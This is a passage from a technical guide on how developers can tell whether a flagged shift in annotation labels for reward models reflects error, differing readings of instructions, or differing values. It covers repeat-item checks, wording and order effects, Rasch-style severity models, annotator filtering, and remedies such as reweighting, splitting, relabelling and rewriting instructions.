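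A comparison source is more useful for detecting bias when its errors have different causes from those of the source being checked. Climate scientists found a shared bias in early ocean temperatures by estimating global temperature separately from land and ocean readings. The two estimates agreed in most years, but from 1900 to 1930 the ocean-based one was on average 0.26 °C colder, according to Scimex's *Early 20th century oceans might have been warmer than we thought*. Comparing ships' readings only with each other might not have revealed this bias if all the ships measured the water in the same faulty way.

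An AI system that runs the code, checks the proof or looks up the cited source is a more independent source of labels than one that reads two answers and picks the better one. Its errors depend more on the tests it runs and the sources it finds than on what human annotators liked. A developer can check this on a trusted sample by counting how often the system and the annotators make the same mistakes. If they err together much more often than expected from their separate error rates, the system is a poor check on the annotators' labels, however accurate it is.

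## Deciding whether a flagged difference is an error, and what to do about it

A stable flag can show that source C began choosing longer responses more often in week 11 and that the other sources did not, but this doesn't establish that C is wrong. C's annotators may be making mistakes, they may understand the instructions differently from everyone else, or they may understand them well and hold different values. A remedy that suits one of these cases can make another worse.

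### Disagreement as error and as information

Most quality control treats disagreement as error. A reward model gives each response a single score, so someone has to decide what should raise that score, and a developer who has written instructions can reasonably expect labelers to follow them.

Perspectivists take the opposing view that many judgements have no single correct label, and that the differences between annotators are information worth keeping. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that majority votes and averages discard the record of who held each view and why. A model trained on these aggregated labels then learns the norms of whoever is best represented among the annotators.

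*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built around this view, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. A contractor that hired more educated staff might therefore start giving lower harm ratings without anyone making a mistake. But annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the requests. The rest could come from individual values, different readings of the task or noise.

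One request in that dataset asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Annotators disagreed strongly about it, and they can defend either seeing it as a research question or seeing it as a danger to a vulnerable reader. Li and colleagues had told participants to follow their own values, so a rating could be wrong only if it didn't express the annotator's view. If a developer's policy allows such facts in an academic context, however, even a sincere "harmful" label is an error relative to that policy, though it may still be a good reason to reconsider the policy.

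The error view does better on a factual example. In a case from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), someone asked an AI system whether you can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find. One annotator scored the system's accurate explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. If the labels are supposed to measure accuracy, the 15 is a mistake, and keeping it as a minority opinion would train a reward model to penalize a correct answer. Perspectivists still have a point about factual questions that leave a convention unspecified, such as the exam question on metal fatigue that had two equally standard limits.

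The choice between the two views therefore depends largely on what the instructions asked for, but also on when the difference appeared. People's values rarely change in a week, so a difference that appears suddenly points to a change in the labelling process or the staff, whereas a constant difference could easily reflect values.

### Check the records for a dated cause

The easiest check is to look up what happened around the date of the break. A software fault that stored choices the wrong way round is plainly an error, and the developer may be able to recover the intended labels from the raw logs. New instructions are evidence that labelers began reading the task differently.

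If C's staff changed, the developer can compare the annotators who worked in both periods with the newcomers. Suppose the long-standing annotators still choose the longer response 60% of the time, while the newcomers, who now supply half the labels, choose it 76% of the time. In that case, hiring explains all of C's 8-point rise. The newcomers may be less skilled or hold different values, so the remaining checks should concentrate on them.

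### Give the same annotator the same item again

An annotator who contradicts their own earlier label can't have been expressing a settled view both times. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such contradictions in PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations. In each, one annotator had scored identical replies to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The 44 cases don't show how common such contradictions are, because the team kept only those that differed by at least 15 points.

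The team judged that in 25 of the cases the annotator had no real opinion to express, as with the greeting. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The team attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. These categories depend on the researchers' interpretation of each case, and the surrounding conversation may also have differed between occasions.

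Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of an annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but too few to measure consistency precisely. If an annotator repeats their own choice 80% of the time, the rate observed in 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

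Comparing a flagged source's repeat labels from before and after the break can help explain the change. If C's annotators contradict themselves more often after week 11, carelessness or confusion is a likely cause. If they are as consistent as before, they are probably following some rule, which may or may not be the one in the instructions.

Consistency doesn't rule out bias. An annotator who always picks the longer response will give the same label every time they see a pair. A careful annotator who is right 80% of the time on hard pairs, with independent errors each time, will repeat their label on only 68% of them ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A filter that removes inconsistent annotators would keep the first annotator and might drop the second.

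### Change the order and the wording

Some labels depend on how the interface presents the item. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms with three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent apart from the wording:

| Subject of the two requests | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points | Change in the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 5% | 0.0 points |
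| Reverse-engineering an app | 22% | +1.1 points |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | −14.9 points |

The wording changed individual annotators' ratings about equally often in the last two pairs, but the ratings shifted clearly in one direction only in the reactor pair. Annotators who changed their ratings of the app requests moved in both directions, and their changes nearly cancelled out. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, so collecting more ratings of either version would not remove the difference. But the two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent. One researcher judged them to be equivalent, and the higher-rated version explicitly mentioned ignoring alarms.

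Question order can also shift labels in one direction. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions, running from mild disrespect to calls for genocide, about each of 70 social media comments, and then reversed the order of the questions. Four of the models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. In the most affected model, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would turn a 50% chance into 35%.

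To apply this check to a flagged source, the developer randomly splits the source's annotators into two halves and gives each half a different version of the same items. For preference labels, the two versions show the responses in opposite positions. If C's new lean appears only with the layout it adopted in week 11, the layout is probably the cause.

### Test whether annotators understand the criterion differently

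Two annotators can each pass every consistency check even if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". One way to look for such differences is to test for *differential item functioning*. The idea comes from educational testing, where a question functions differently if two groups of equal overall ability perform differently on it. For labels, the test checks whether sources still differ on one kind of item after adjusting for how strict each source is overall.

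In this constructed example, C and the other sources judge equal numbers of three kinds of response. The cells give the share marked harmful:

| Kind of response | Other sources | C, if stricter about everything | C, if it reads "harmful" differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Dangerous instructions | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| Facts about self-harm | 40% | 52% | 76% |
| All responses | 40% | 52% | 52% |

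C's overall rate is 52% in both cases, so comparing averages can't distinguish them. In the first case, C is stricter by about the same amount on every kind of response. In the second, the whole difference comes from responses about self-harm, perhaps because C's annotators think "harmful" covers any mention of an upsetting subject.

The Rasch model of rater severity can test this formally, once it has an extra term for each kind of response. The log-odds that source $j$ marks a response of kind $k$ as harmful are

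$$h + a_j + m_{jk}$$

where $h$ is the harmfulness of the response, $a_j$ is the source's general readiness to mark things harmful, and $m_{jk}$ is its extra readiness for that kind of response. If C is merely stricter, every $m_{jk}$ is near zero. As with other comparisons between sources, only differences count, so the last column could also describe a source that is much stricter in general but unusually lenient about insults and dangerous instructions. The analyst has to decide which kinds of response all sources probably read alike.

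Sachdeva and Boudol fitted terms of this kind to nine AI models, using a scale estimated from human ratings as the reference. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's ratings differed significantly from what its overall strictness implied. The models were more likely than expected to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it dehumanizing or a call for violence or genocide. Reading the largest disagreements suggested that the models interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did and applied the hate speech label more broadly.

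*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that annotators of different ages and personalities differed in their patterns of answers to a set of questions about hate speech, but it notes that these patterns don't directly show how the annotators' beliefs differ.

A constant difference in strictness between annotators is less of a problem. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of AI systems for harms to disabled people, four annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) accepts such differences as long as each rater applies their own standard consistently, because the statistical model can then adjust for them. These differences also matter less for preference labels, since a strict annotator marks down both responses.

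Even a clear result from this test doesn't show whether C's annotators misunderstood the policy on self-harm or understood it and think it wrong. A simple experiment is to give a random half of them a clarified instruction with examples. If that half's gap with the other sources closes, they had probably misread the policy. If the gap remains and they can describe the policy correctly, they probably disagree with it.

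The developer can also ask labellers what influenced their judgements. Arzberger and colleagues had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their background had shaped each judgement. The two rounds of labelling took 32 minutes on average, so this method suits a small sample. Labellers' explanations may also be unreliable, since people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had never made.

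### Why filtering can remove a minority's view

A common response to poor consistency is to drop the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results in their appendix show a lower figure. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and compared the majority verdicts. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the 17 and 11 prompts together.

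Even 11% is a large effect for a routine cleaning step, but it doesn't show that the cleaned labels are better. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter mainly removed permissive annotators. It measured consistency without repeated items, by comparing how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe, so an annotator who distinguishes them carefully can look less consistent than one who condemns them all.

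Filtering annotators by agreement can erase a minority view. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a question about self-harm harmful and three don't. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, while each of the three agrees with only two. A filter that removes the annotators who agree least with the others will drop those three first, turning a 70% majority into a unanimous one.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of filtering annotators by their labels. The two datasets it used included known spammers, meaning people who had failed separate quality checks. They made up 19 of 123 annotators in a set of AI safety ratings and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowd workers. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the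 average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators.

Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which is another reason not to equate consistency with quality. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets, so the 5% limit is a rough guide. Attention checks and completion times are safer grounds for removing an annotator, because they don't depend on the person's opinions.

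### Choosing a remedy

#### Leave the labels and report the disagreement

When annotators differ in values, or a flagged difference is too small or unstable to act on, the developer can keep all the labels and report results with and without the flagged source, or separately for each group of annotators.

*DisaBench* shows how much uncertainty a single harm rate can leave out. Two annotators agreed on 382 AI responses, of which 17.5% were harmful. They disagreed on another 143, and an additional rater judged 57 of those harmful, raising the overall rate to 23.6%. Without that rater, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 13%, if none of the disputed responses were harmful, to 40%, if all of them were. Dropping the disputed responses and reporting 17.5% would look precise but exclude the hardest cases.

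If the difference is an error, leaving the labels uncorrected does harm because training can amplify the error. A single reward model will also average the groups' views unless the developer models them separately.

#### Subtract the estimated shift

Subtraction works for averages and rates when several good neighbours agree on the size of the shift and the developer has reason to think it is an error. If C's share rose by 8 points because of a layout fault, subtracting 8 points corrects the weekly figures. It doesn't show which of C's labels are wrong, so it can't correct the individual labels used for training. The closest equivalent to subtraction there is a bias parameter in the training method.

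The estimated shift may also be an average of very different effects. In the example with three kinds of response, C's overall rate of harmful labels is 12 points above the others'. If the whole gap comes from self-harm, subtracting 12 points everywhere corrects the overall rate but lowers two rates that were already accurate, insults from 50% to 38% and dangerous instructions from 30% to 18%. The self-harm rate is still far too high, at 64% compared with 40% for the other sources. If C's view is legitimate, subtraction also replaces it with the majority's and makes the data look as if everyone agreed.

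#### Lower the source's weight

Giving a source less weight works well for random error, such as when annotators often contradict themselves, but poorly for systematic bias. Halving C's weight reduces the error in the pooled share only from 1.6 points to 0.9. Setting it to zero removes that error, but also discards a fifth of the data and any view that only C's annotators hold.

Giving a source less weight is especially risky when it labels most of a certain kind of material, because that material then also has less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by consistency, but say it is still unknown whether this produces better reward models.

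#### Split the source at the break

Berkeley Earth, a research group that maintains a global temperature record, splits station records instead of adjusting them. Its method finds breaks by comparing neighbouring stations, cuts each record at those points, and combines the fragments into a map of temperatures (Rohde and Hausfather, 2020, *The Berkeley Earth Land/Ocean Temperature Record*). Each fragment gets its own baseline, which the program estimates together with the regional temperature. In 2012, the group cut 36,866 records an average of 3.9 times each, producing about 180,000 fragments (Mosher and Hausfather, 2012). The latest version still uses this technique and covers 58,311 stations (Rohde, Calvert and Hausfather, 2026, *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*).

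The equivalent for labels is to treat C as a new annotator from week 11, as when combining neighbour comparison with an annotator model. This suits a clear break with an unknown cause, because the developer doesn't have to decide which of C's two levels was right.

Short fragments can contain too little data for detailed estimates. For stations with less than five years of data, Berkeley Earth takes the seasonal cycle from the surrounding temperature map instead of fitting a separate one. Similarly, two weeks of labels after a break may be enough to estimate C's overall lean, but not its separate leans on essays and code. False breaks make this problem worse by creating more short fragments. Berkeley Earth acknowledged in its 2011 draft, quoted in Climate Audit's *BEST, Menne Slices* (2011), that unnecessary cuts can amplify noise, though it expected them to leave the trend unbiased.

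Climate Audit, a blog critical of these methods, raises a more serious objection. Suppose a growing town slowly warms a weather station, which then moves to a cooler suburb. The move undoes the false warming, but splitting the record at the move discards the drop in temperature and keeps the slow rise.

The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose all five contractors drift towards longer responses by 1 point a week, and each returns to the right level by retraining its annotators every eight weeks, on a staggered schedule. The pooled share is then about 4 points too high throughout. If a developer cuts every record at each retraining and realigns the fragments, this removes the corrections but keeps the drift, and after 20 weeks the pooled share is nearly 20 points too high. A break that restores a source to its proper level should therefore stay in the record.

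This requires most sources to drift in the same direction, and the blog post gives little evidence of how much it affects temperatures. Chan and colleagues found that Berkeley Earth's record and their own adjusted one show consistent warming when averaged over continents. This agreement doesn't answer the objection, because both methods remove sudden drops. The test against the US reference network is better evidence, because the corrected averages didn't warm noticeably faster than the reference stations in the few years the test covered.

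#### Relabel the items

Relabelling suits factual errors and recording faults that affect a limited number of items. New annotators should work without seeing the original labels and, as with a trusted sample, ideally differ from the original annotators in whatever caused the problem.

Which items are rechecked matters as much as who rechecks them. Reviewers of an AI evaluation often recheck only the items on which the model and the human answer key disagree. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulated this with 100 items. To make the answer key, two people who were each right 80% of the time labelled every item, and a third settled their disagreements. A model that was right about 76% of the time labelled the same items. Its true recall, the share of positive items it found, was 0.77, but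 its recall measured against the human key was 0.63. After a fourth person rechecked the items on which the key and the model disagreed, measured recall rose to 0.80, slightly above its true value.

One run with 100 items is too small to separate 0.80 from 0.77, but the expected results can be calculated from the same assumptions, if all errors are independent:

| What the model is measured against | Expected accuracy of the model |
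|---|---|
| The true answers | 76% |
| The original human key | 71% |
| The key after a perfect recheck of disagreements | 78% |
| The key after a recheck by someone who is right 80% of the time | 81% |

The recheck by an ordinary person raises the key's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but the model's measured accuracy goes from 5 points too low to 5 points too high. The recheck can only add agreements with the model, and it skips items on which the model and the key made the same mistake. If the model's errors are correlated with the key's, there are more such items and the overstatement grows. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well, and scaling up the errors found there, removes this distortion if the rechecks are accurate.

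#### Rewrite the instructions

New instructions are appropriate when label sources understand the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving concrete examples and asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of asking one question about overall quality. Sometimes the answer options need changing too. For the hate speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol used, the developers reduced a question about genocide from five options to two after finding that people didn't use the five as an ordered scale.

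Rewriting the annotation instructions doesn't repair existing labels, and unless the developer introduces the changes in stages, it can cause a new abrupt shift in the labels from every source at once. It can also settle a dispute about values without anyone noticing. For example, telling annotators that facts about self-harm are always harmful would make them agree, but only because the developer had chosen a side. That may be the right decision, but the developer should record it as a policy choice rather than a correction of errors.

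### Matching the remedy to the finding

The rows follow the order of the checks, except for the last, which applies at any stage.

| What the checks show | Likely explanation | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records show a software or recording fault on that date | Error in the process | Recover the labels from the logs, or relabel | Missing other affected items |
| Annotators often contradict themselves on repeated items | Carelessness, confusion or no real opinion | Lower their weight, or relabel with more people | Removing careful people who had hard items |
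| Labels change with order or wording | Effect of the presentation | Randomize the presentation, and subtract the shift from past averages | Assuming the effect is the same for all material |
| One kind of item stands out, and clearer instructions close the gap | Different reading of the criterion | Rewrite the instructions, and split the source at the break | Creating a new break in every source |
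| The gap remains, and the instructions leave the judgement open | Different values | Keep the labels and report the groups separately | Hiding the disagreement in an average |
| The gap remains, and the labels contradict facts or a clear instruction | Consistent bias | Relabel a random sample, then correct for the bias in training | Using relabellers who share the bias |
| The break is clear, but no check explains it | Unknown | Split the source at the break | Keeping a drift and discarding its repair |
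| The flag comes and goes with the settings | Possibly chance | Leave the labels and collect more shared items | Letting a real fault continue |
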